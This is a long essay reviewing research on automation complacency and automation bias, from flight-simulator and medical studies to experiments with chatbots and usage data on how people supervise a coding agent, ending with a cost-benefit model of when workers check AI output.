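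This objection somewhat weakens the evidence from the 1993 experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that some people caught fewer failures, but not that they looked at the engine readings less than they should have. Neglecting the engine may have been the best way to do well at tracking and fuel management. But this doesn't explain as well why the people with changing automation caught more failures, since they had the same three tasks and the same half-hour sessions. Unless those people did worse at tracking or fuel management, the others could have caught as many failures too.

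In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further, arguing that the label "complacency" renames the missed signal without explaining it, a complaint that SKYbrary's entry repeats. They also argue that complacency can't be disproved as an explanation, because investigators call a crew complacent when it misses a failure, but nobody asks whether a crew that caught one was complacent too.

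Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended concepts of this kind in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), arguing that a large body of experiments supports these concepts and that researchers can measure them and use them to predict performance. To defend complacency this way, researchers need to measure how people monitor without relying on whether they miss anything.

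In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured how thoroughly people checked an automated aid. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended how to handle them. Participants could verify a diagnosis by opening the plant's readings. The researchers compared the readings each participant opened with the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. Someone who opened three of six necessary readings would have done half the necessary checking, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

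By this measure, participants checked too little. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, those who accepted it tended to have checked the least, although some who checked too little still rejected it. Participants who had seen some of the aid's rare failures in training checked more.

These results deal with the charge of circularity, because the researchers measured checking separately from its consequences and found that the two were related. They don't fully meet Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the standard was a complete check of each diagnosis, which may be more than the best use of a person's time requires. That standard is sensible for a plant where a wrong repair is dangerous, but an analyst who applied it to every figure in every summary might save no time over writing the summaries herself.

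Dekker and Hollnagel are also partly right. "She opened three of the six readings" describes what went wrong better than "she was complacent" does, and a manager can see from it what to change. The word "complacency" is useful mainly as a name for such measurements.

### How attention, experience and temperament combine

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combine these findings in a single model. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both.

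The model starts with a person's *complacency potential*, her tendency to monitor too little. This depends partly on her own attitudes and partly on how reliable and consistent the system is. Whether she acts on this tendency depends on her situation, such as how many other tasks she has and how tired she is. If she does, she gives less attention to the system and to the information she could check it against.

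At first, a worker's inattention does no harm, because the system is usually right and she saves time. It matters only when the system fails, because she then misses a problem or accepts wrong advice.

An analyst's complacency potential rises when she uses the system without incident and falls when she notices a failure. If she skips her checks for a week without trouble, she is more likely to skip them the week after. Skipping them also makes her less likely to notice the failures that would lower her complacency potential.

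The model fits the 1993 results. Constant reliability lets the tendency grow, changes in reliability interrupt it, and a person with only one task has no reason to shift her attention elsewhere. But Parasuraman and Manzey already knew those results when they built the model, so the fit is not an independent test. The model also includes many influences without saying how strong each one is, so it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict it.

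Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. According to the model, uneventful experience with a working machine makes people complacent, so practice might not help because it adds more of that experience.

Researchers have also tried to measure how much people differ in complacency potential. Most items in the standard questionnaire, from 1993, are about trust in particular machines, such as whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items that don't mention specific devices and gave them to 475 people online. Based on the answers, the items fell into two groups. Some measured how much people like to use automation to lighten their workload, and the others measured how much they think automation needs watching.

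The respondents then read about hypothetical situations with a heavy workload and various levels of risk, and said how often they would monitor the system in each. Only their attitudes to monitoring predicted their answers. People who thought automation needed watching said they would check it more often, with a correlation of 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in answers. How much they liked using automation to save work made no significant difference.

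The attitudes to monitoring were also unrelated to scores on the older questionnaire. That may explain why people who scored as complacent on it unexpectedly caught more failures. The older questionnaire seems to measure how much people like machines, and a person can like a machine and still monitor it. GoTo's question about trusting AI more than one's own judgment has the same weakness, because it doesn't measure whether workers think the AI needs checking.

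The new scale has not yet been shown to predict behaviour. Someone who has just agreed that automation needs watching will naturally say that she would watch it. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that recording where people look would be better evidence than asking them.

### Reading drafts and supervising agents

An analyst reading an AI summary isn't monitoring a live display, so she can wait until she has nothing else to do. Even then, she could give the summary her full attention for an hour and not find the false 14% unless she opened the source. People with a single task in the 1993 experiments caught failures very efficiently, but they could see each malfunction in the readings in front of them.

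Her decision whether to open it when other work is waiting is the better parallel. Leaving it closed is like looking away from the engine readings, because both are nearly always harmless.

Supervising an AI agent is closer to the flight simulation. The agent works through a long series of steps while the user does something else, and some of its mistakes are hard to undo if she notices them late. The best usage data come from Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic in which its AI model, Claude, edits files and runs commands.

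Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude. New users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the figure is over 40% for people who have used the tool about 750 times. It also reports that new users interrupt Claude in about 5% of turns (a turn is one instruction and the work that follows it), and experienced users in about 9%.

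The rise in automatic approval looks like complacency, with people no longer checking each step after hundreds of sessions in which little went wrong. But the rise in interruptions suggests that they have found a better way to monitor, letting the agent work and stepping in when it goes off course instead of approving every harmless command. An interruption also means something different for new and experienced users, because a new user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while an experienced user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt.

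Part of the change may have little to do with vigilance. By default, the tool then required approval for each action, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that some users may have been changing the settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who disliked the tool are also unlikely to have reached 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

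The interruption rates are hard to interpret because turns differ in length. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An instruction from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. Knowing a task well isn't the same as having used the tool for a long time. But if experienced users' turns were longer in the same proportion, they would interrupt less often for the amount of work they supervise, at 0.75 times per 100 actions compared with once for new users.

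Interruptions also don't measure how many mistakes users miss. The Decoder suggests that experienced users set more ambitious tasks. If Claude goes wrong more often on those, a 9% interruption rate could mean that experienced users catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

The same 400,000 sessions offer some support for the view that experts monitor more selectively. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who decides the plan and leaves the details to the agent may be focusing on what matters most. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success that Anthropic could verify from signs such as passed tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions.

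This evidence has two problems. Claude rated people's expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so a user who monitored closely was more likely to count as an expert. The measure of success also comes from the session record, so an error that neither the user nor a test noticed, which is the kind complacency produces, could count as a success.

To find out what people miss, researchers have to plant an error and see who catches it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

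Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests for approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they could have lost something by approving a dangerous command. The drop from 17% to 5% may reflect tiredness, or it may appear because people who approve everything quickly get through more requests.

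In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests. That rate alone isn't evidence of complacency, because nearly all the commands are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which is more telling. Reviewing a plan means making a decision about the work itself, while a request for permission interrupts the work, much as the engine readings competed with the tracking task. A user who rejects a plan must at least have read it, though she may only have wanted something different.

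The planted command is better evidence, because everyone should have refused it. The testers' decline is also in the direction the model of complacency predicts, although a short series of harmless requests is poor evidence that the next one is safe. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user has a 95% chance of seeing none in 50 requests. By the 50th request in the session, about 19 in 20 testers approved the planted command when it came.

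## Automation bias: how people come to accept a wrong answer

Reduced monitoring explains errors such as a tester approving a dangerous command without reading it. It explains less well why an analyst who has carefully read the AI's figure of 14% would copy it into a client's presentation when a report on her desk gives 4%. Automation bias covers both cases.

The analyst can go wrong at several points between seeing the 14% and using it. She may never open the report, because the AI has already given her a number. She may open it, see the 4% and discount it, assuming the AI has newer data. Or she may think the report agrees with the AI, because she takes a line about "accelerating growth" as support for 14% and overlooks the table that shows 4%. The client gets the same false figure in all three cases, so counting errors can't show which one happened.

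### Students flying with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight short flights. They had to track a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 of these events. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events, and a student who missed one of these made an omission error. For another six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a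 student who followed it made a commission error. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
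| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid faced the same six events with the same instruments and missed almost none, so the events weren't hard to see. Among students with the aid, commission errors were even more common than omissions. Only one made none, and nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the gap between the groups as a serious warning about cockpit design. But the students responded correctly to about five more events in 100 with the aid than without it. They got 11 more right of the 88 events it handled properly, and about six fewer of the other 12. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have helped overall until it was wrong on about one event in five. This calculation counts all events equally, but in a real cockpit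 one missed warning can matter more than a hundred routine button presses.

The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of the events when it announced 94%. Automation bias can therefore occur without overtrust. Both kinds of error were associated with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

### Not looking, or not believing

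Skitka studied why people obey wrong instructions in an experiment where they didn't have to look for evidence. Seventy students imagined that they were flying an aircraft, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to turn off, with different information about the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

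Students who knew what the gauges showed mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. In a similar scenario about an overheating car, 69 other students averaged −0.01. If people discounted evidence that contradicts a machine, both groups should have leaned towards the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the flight task made commission errors for much the same reason they made omission errors, which is that they hadn't checked the gauges.

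That account is convincing for the flight task, where the moving target needed constant attention, but it may not extend to the analyst. Skitka's scenarios stated the reliability of each source as a percentage, which left little room for bias. The analyst has to guess whether the AI or the industry report is more likely to be right, and a person who tends to trust machines can guess in the AI's favour. Some of the students did favour one source. The near-zero average in the aircraft scenario combined one cluster who tended to side with the computer and another who tended to side with the gauges.

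The evidence for the third path, in which people read the situation as agreeing with the machine, comes from professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes went wrong. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but which had been absent. For example, a pilot who shuts down an engine because of a false fire warning might recall other signs of a fire.

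It's unclear when such memories form. They help explain why the pilot accepted the warning only if he believed at the time that he saw the other signs. If he filled in the signs afterwards to make sense of what he had done, the memories would make the mistake harder to learn from, because he would remember his instruments confirming the warning.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Medicine has tested professionals more thoroughly than any other field, because doctors have used software for diagnosis and prescribing for decades. *Automation bias*, a 2012 review of 74 studies by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, pooled the results of comparable trials and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms. If doctors without software get 30 difficult cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 38. Most of the errors would therefore have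 happened anyway. Readers can easily forget this when a study reports only how many people agreed with a faulty machine.

In the eight extra errors, the doctor could have reached the right answer alone. Friedman and colleagues observed in 1999 that some doctors abandoned their own correct diagnosis after using diagnostic software. Failing to examine the evidence can't explain those cases, because the doctors had already examined it and diagnosed correctly.

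The same applies in part to radiologists, whose job is to look at the evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. In the main set of 40 images, the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

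So experience reduced the harm considerably, but most of it remained. The suggestion probably changed how a radiologist interpreted an ambiguous shadow, since she has to look at the image anyway, though she may look less closely when it comes with a rating. The drop overstates the harm for two reasons. First, choosing between neighbouring points on the scale can be a matter of judgment, and a radiologist who was one point off counted as wrong. Second, the trial compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 images she would have rated correctly without any suggestion.

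In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

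Only three of the six cases contained errors, so an average drop of 14 points across all six means a drop of about 28 points on those three, if the other three were unaffected. That is a big effect for people trained to evaluate AI output. But this trial also lacks an unaided group. A doctor who gets a faulty recommendation loses the help that a good one would have given, and may also be misled. Only being misled is automation bias, but the 14-point drop includes both effects. In the American trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors without AI averaged 74% on a different set of cases, about the same as Qazi's doctors with the faulty advice. The cases and scoring differ too much for a real comparison, but half-wrong advice may have left the doctors no worse off than no advice.

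### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included answers given without AI, and its experiments are the most informative so far about how ordinary people use a chatbot. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one. Shaw and Nave propose AI as a third system, outside the head, and use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting its answers with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking.

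The three experiments and a small additional online sample involved 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Participants solved seven puzzles of a type designed to suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is that the ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

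An assistant based on GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, in a university laboratory, 121 people worked without the assistant and 238 had access to it. Those without it got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the assistant was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty.

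People with access to the chat opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. If they received 100 correct and 100 faulty answers, they would accept about 93 of the correct ones and 80 of the faulty ones. So 54% of the answers they accepted would be correct, compared with 50% of the answers they received. Their rejections would be more informative, because about 20 of the 27 answers they rejected would be faulty.

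Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish two kinds of things, offers a standard measure of this called d′ ("d prime"). It converts each follow rate into a position on the normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(0.927) − z(0.798) ≈ 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62

At zero, people can't tell correct answers from faulty ones at all. Under the usual assumptions, a value of 0.62 means that someone shown one correct and one faulty answer side by side would pick the correct one about 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the later experiments, people who got no bonus or feedback discriminated even less:

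| Group | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |

These are poor results for puzzles that a person can check by adding two numbers. Having the assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% among those without it, and confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who had received more faulty answers. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between puzzles with correct and faulty advice. Confidence still predicted accuracy to some extent, since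 for a given kind of advice, an answer rated 10 points higher had 22% greater odds of being right.

The 80% figure overstates how often the AI caused people to get a puzzle wrong. The faulty advice always gave the intuitive wrong answer, and people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" the AI would have given the same answer on their own. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but it could only affect the 52.8% on which people opened the chat. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives an estimated drop of about 27 points on those puzzles. So for every 100 times people consulted the AI and got a faulty answer, they accepted about 80, and in about 27 cases the AI made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. They would probably have got most of the remaining 53 wrong anyway.

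Shaw and Nave count an answer as "surrender" if the person asked the assistant and then gave its faulty answer. Someone who worked on the puzzle, arrived at 10 cents herself, and then had the assistant confirm it would also count as having surrendered. The experiments show that people adopt faulty answers, but not that they had stopped thinking, because Shaw and Nave didn't record how people reached their answers.

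People still did better overall with an assistant that was wrong half the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of about 51%, compared with 45.8% without it. The other two experiments show gains of similar size. By the same arithmetic, the assistant would have had to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles to lower the average. In the flight simulation, one wrong response in five would have been enough. Without the aid, the students there were almost perfect on the events it got wrong, so bad advice could lower their scores much more than those of people who failed most of the puzzles anyway. Shaw himself told Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?* that "turning off thought can be a good thing".

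People who scored higher on a three-question scale of trust in AI opened the chat more often and followed more of its faulty answers, which is the result most relevant to the surveys about trusting AI over oneself. In the first experiment, the odds of following faulty advice were about 3.5 times as high for people who scored one standard deviation above the average, which would raise an 80% follow rate to roughly 93%. Earlier research often found that stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour, so this result is a reason to take the survey answers seriously. But participants filled in the scale after the puzzles, when those who had just relied on the assistant had a reason to say they trusted it. The scale also measured only trust in AI, not trust in AI compared with oneself. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer faulty answers.

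These findings may not fully carry over to an office. Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer are unusual, and a false growth rate in a summary doesn't normally match what the reader would have guessed. That could make it easier to reject than "10 cents", though an analyst with no guess of her own has nothing to compare it with. She is also doing her job, whereas participants in the second and third experiments were mostly or entirely recruited online, and nearly all had little to lose. In the third experiment, money and immediate feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected faulty advice, but they still followed most of it.

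Shaw and Nave decided when the assistant was wrong, so their results describe how people respond to wrong answers, not how often they will get them. This makes the age of the model, GPT-4o, less important. Current models have long since overtaken it and would rarely get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, but people who see fewer wrong answers might be even less prepared for them.

Self-selection is a more serious limit, because the follow rates cover only puzzles on which people chose to ask for help. Someone who asks for help probably wants an answer she can use, while a worker whose employer puts an AI summary at the top of every document didn't ask for help. Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" in an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026).

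### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The puzzles allowed only right and wrong answers. At work, people can usually also admit that they don't know. An analyst who can't find a reliable growth rate can leave the space blank or tell the client that no good estimate exists. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects such admissions in five experiments with 3,132 people.

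Marcoccia and colleagues asked all participants the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any of them. They picked details that are hard to find in written text so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always make something up. Participants without AI declined 36% of the time in the first experiment and 44% in the second. With access to the AI, participants declined 6% and 3% of the time.

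The third of the five experiments also asked about confidence. Without money at stake, it averaged 30 out of 100 among people who answered alone and 76 among people who could ask the AI. The fourth shows most clearly where the wrong answers came from. These are the results for participants who had no money at stake:

| Out of 100 responses | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" or no real answer | 32 | 2 |
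| Correct | 28 | 11 |
| Wrong | 40 | 87 |

With AI available, there were 47 more wrong answers per 100. On net, 30 of them replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a correct answer. The 17 are clearly a loss, since people gave up an answer they knew or would have guessed. An experiment that measured only accuracy would have missed the other 30, because neither "I don't know" nor a wrong answer counts as correct. But the difference matters to the analyst's client, who is much better off with a blank space than a false 14%.

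Small payments for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones made people rely on the AI somewhat less, but they still declined far less often than people without it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people could not choose whether to consult it. Among people with no money at stake, 1% declined, compared with 35% of those who saw no AI answer. Unrequested advice had about the same effect as requested advice, which partly addresses the concern about self-selection in Shaw and Nave's work.

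The results of Marcoccia and colleagues could reflect sensible delegation, even though the advice was nearly always wrong. They argue that the wrong advice rules this out, but the participants didn't know it was wrong, and whether it is sensible to follow a source depends on what one knows about it. A person whose chatbot usually gets facts right, and who has no idea what colour the turtle in an animated film was, can sensibly pass on its answer. Marcoccia and colleagues themselves found that GPT-5.5 and other leading models often got most of the six questions right, though all of them failed on the hardest one. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

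The better evidence of a mistake is the loss of 17 correct answers, together with the confidence of 76 out of 100. Some people must have preferred the AI's invention to their own memory of the film. Capraro told IBM's Think website that this looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether" than taking a second opinion. He contrasted it with the usual finding that people move only part of the way towards a human adviser's answer. This contrast is partly due to the type of question, because people can move a third of the way from 143 pounds to 163 but have no such middle option when choosing between a green turtle and a red one.

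### People who follow some advice and not other advice

Nearly everyone so far has seemed inclined to accept what the machine tells them, but some research on public administration has found otherwise. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias.

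Their test is whether people give special weight to advice *because* a machine produced it, whereas Skitka's is whether people with an aid miss what they would otherwise have seen. Both results can be true, since people may rely too much on any adviser who seems competent, human or not. If so, "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for a general weakness that automation exposes more often, because software gives more advice than colleagues do.

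Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, such as a stereotype about an ethnic minority. In their second experiment, members of the public showed it about equally for algorithmic and human advice. Civil servants didn't show it in the one experiment that tested them. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and officials may have been unusually careful.

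Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, looked for the same pattern in hiring. They asked 260 German speakers, most of whom had never been involved in hiring, to choose applicants for two jobs using scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. Half of the participants saw scores that were 10 points lower (out of 100) for applicants with Turkish names than for equally qualified applicants with German names. Participants could change any score.

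About 60% of those who saw the biased scores didn't report the bias when asked directly. Yet people changed the biased scores more than the fair ones, by an average of 11.8 points per applicant compared with 9.5. They tended to raise Turkish applicants' scores and lower German applicants' scores. People seem to sense that a particular score is off, and correct it, without seeing the pattern behind it. But their corrections were too small. A comparison of the two conditions shows that participants closed, on average, about 4 points of the 10-point gap across the four pairs of equally qualified German and Turkish applicants.

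Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found little sign of selective adherence. They compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of the corrections in each of the two hiring rounds. Only one of the six correlations was significant, and it was weak (−0.16). If there were no real relationship and the six tests were independent, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one result that strong. The link between attitudes and noticing the bias was clearer, with people who held more negative attitudes more likely to overlook it. That would be enough to do harm, because a reviewer who doesn't see a problem has no reason to look for more of it.

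Selective adherence also suggests another explanation for the puzzle results. Most people already half believe the wrong answer of "10 cents", so the assistant only had to confirm it. If it had said that the ball cost 80 cents, far more people would probably have objected. Similarly, an analyst is most likely to accept the false 14% if she has heard all year that the market is booming. She might check a correct figure of 4% from the same AI because it contradicts what she has heard.

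## Why output goes unchecked: the cost of checking and pressure at work

The analyst may also leave the 14% unchecked even if she isn't convinced it is right. Suppose she has four more summaries due by five o'clock, thinks this one might contain an error, and expects that nobody would trace the error to her. Whether she checks depends on how much time and effort a check would take and how much trouble it would save her. She might treat a colleague's draft the same way.

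If this explanation is right, making her doubt the AI more may change little, because she already has doubts. Making the check quicker or giving her a larger personal stake in the result would change more.

### When a check pays

Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds an error that is there, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. A worker who doesn't check loses *pL* on average. If she checks, she pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because she misses some errors. Checking is the cheaper option when

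*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose 2% of outputs contain an error and a check finds 60% of the errors. If an error that gets through costs $500, a check saves $6 on average, so a $10 check isn't worth doing. If the error costs $5,000, the same check saves $60. The $10 check breaks even when an error costs about $833.

Checking 1,000 of the $500 outputs would cost $10,000 and prevent $6,000 in losses, so a worker is right to skip those checks. About 20 errors will get through, and each one will look careless afterwards.

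She can often do better by checking selectively. Suppose 10% of the outputs look odd to her, and 10% of those contain an error. The error rate among the rest is then about 1.1%. For a $500 output, a check is worth $30 if the output looks odd and about $3.30 if it doesn't, so she should check only the odd ones. This works only if errors tend to look odd, which is doubtful for a language model that writes false figures as fluently as true ones.

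A cheap check can be worthwhile even if it rarely finds an error. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* describes a survey by the research company GWI in which 36% of UK business leaders said they check one AI's output with another. If the second AI catches only 10% of the first one's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same sources, it still saves $10 on average on a $5,000 output and costs almost nothing. Stopping there would be a mistake, because the chance of an error is still about 1.8% after the second AI approves the output, and the $10 check by a person is still worth $54.

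### When someone else pays for the error

So far, one person has borne the cost of both the check and the error. At work, the employer or the client usually bears most of the loss from an error. Suppose a check saves $60 on average by reducing the chance of a $5,000 loss. If the worker bears 5% of that loss, through a bad review or an awkward meeting, her share of the saving is $3. If she also bears the check's whole $10 cost, she won't do it, although her employer would pay $10 to save $60. She would need to bear at least a sixth of the loss for the check to be worth its cost to her.

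Her share of the cost matters too. A salaried worker with a quiet afternoon gives up very little by checking, since her employer has already paid for her time. If she bears 5% of the cost as well as 5% of the loss, she pays $0.50 to save $3, and she and her employer agree again. They disagree when she bears a larger share of the cost than of the loss. A quota or a tight deadline raises her share of the cost, because she has to make up the time in the evening.

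| For a $5,000 output and a $10 check | Cost to her | Average saving to her | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bears all of the cost and 5% of the loss | $10 | $3 | No |
| She bears 5% of both | $0.50 | $3 | Yes |
| She bears all of the cost and fears losing $10,000 in pay | $10 | $120 | Yes |

The worker in the last row thinks a single error might get her fired, so she would do even a $100 check that saves her employer only $60. Fear of blame can therefore lead workers to check too much, or to avoid AI where it would have helped.

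GoTo found signs of pressure both to skip checking AI output and to be careful with it. Among its employees, 42% said they would rather risk making mistakes with AI than be seen as "slow" or "replaceable", which discourages checking. A quarter said that using AI lets them avoid real accountability, which leaves them with less to lose if the output is wrong. But 83% worried that they could be blamed or fired for an AI mistake, and 31% had hesitated to use AI because they might be blamed for an error that wasn't theirs.

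### How many workers check

In GoTo's survey, 55% of employees said they don't consistently review AI output for high-stakes work such as client deliverables and financial analyses, and 69% said they don't always double-check it for low-stakes work such as emails and notes. The inequality predicts a difference in this direction, but 14 points is small if an error in a client's financial analysis does many times as much harm as one in an email.

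The 55% includes people who never check and people who check 19 client reports out of 20. It also includes people who check selectively, some of whom may be doing what their employer would want.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. In that study, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% is higher than GoTo's 55%, but it isn't limited to high-stakes work and would include low-stakes uses such as listing ideas for a team lunch.

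The results of a British survey from October 2026 are bleaker. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026) reports that only 24% of 2,000 UK workers verify the information AI gives them, and that 39% had acted on answers that turned out to be wrong or unsuitable. The figures come from O'Reilly's *Employee AI Use Is Moving Faster Than Training and Governance* (2026). O'Reilly sells workplace training, so it benefits commercially from a finding that workers need more of it.

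The 39% probably understates how many workers have acted on wrong answers, because it leaves out those who never found out. It also doesn't show that checking would have been worth the time, since an unsuitable answer may have wasted only five minutes.

Survey answers about how often people check AI output vary widely with the wording of the question, so any single percentage is a poor estimate. In Charter's survey, 71% of workers said they always or usually fact-check AI output, compared with O'Reilly's 24%. GWI found that 29% of business leaders verify AI output "most of the time", although 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

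A consumer survey by the security company F-Secure allows a more useful comparison because it asked about both responsibility and behavior. In *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), 89.5% of respondents said that checking a chatbot's answers is fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they check regularly. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59% accept the responsibility but don't regularly check. F-Secure attributes this gap to automation bias and the effort of checking. Effort alone could explain it, since people can accept that checking is their job and still think most chatbot answers aren't worth the effort.

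### Using output one suspects is wrong

Among GoTo's employees, 43% had used AI output they suspected was faulty, and another 20% said they might do the same. Overtrust is an unlikely explanation for the 43%, since they already doubted the output.

GoTo's figures allow a rough test of how far this behaviour depends on trust. At least a third of the employees who had used suspect output did not say they trust AI more than their own judgment. Even if all of the 28% who did say so had used suspect output, another 15% of employees had also used it.

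The general public also uses AI without much trust. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 US adults. Of those polled, 51% said they use AI for research, but only 21% trust AI-generated information most of the time or almost always. So at least 30% use AI for research without trusting it most of the time, which may be sensible if they check what it tells them.

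Using AI output despite doubts about it can still be over-reliance, but it can also be a good decision. For example, an employee who suspects that an AI's notes of a routine meeting are a bit sloppy may reasonably send them anyway.

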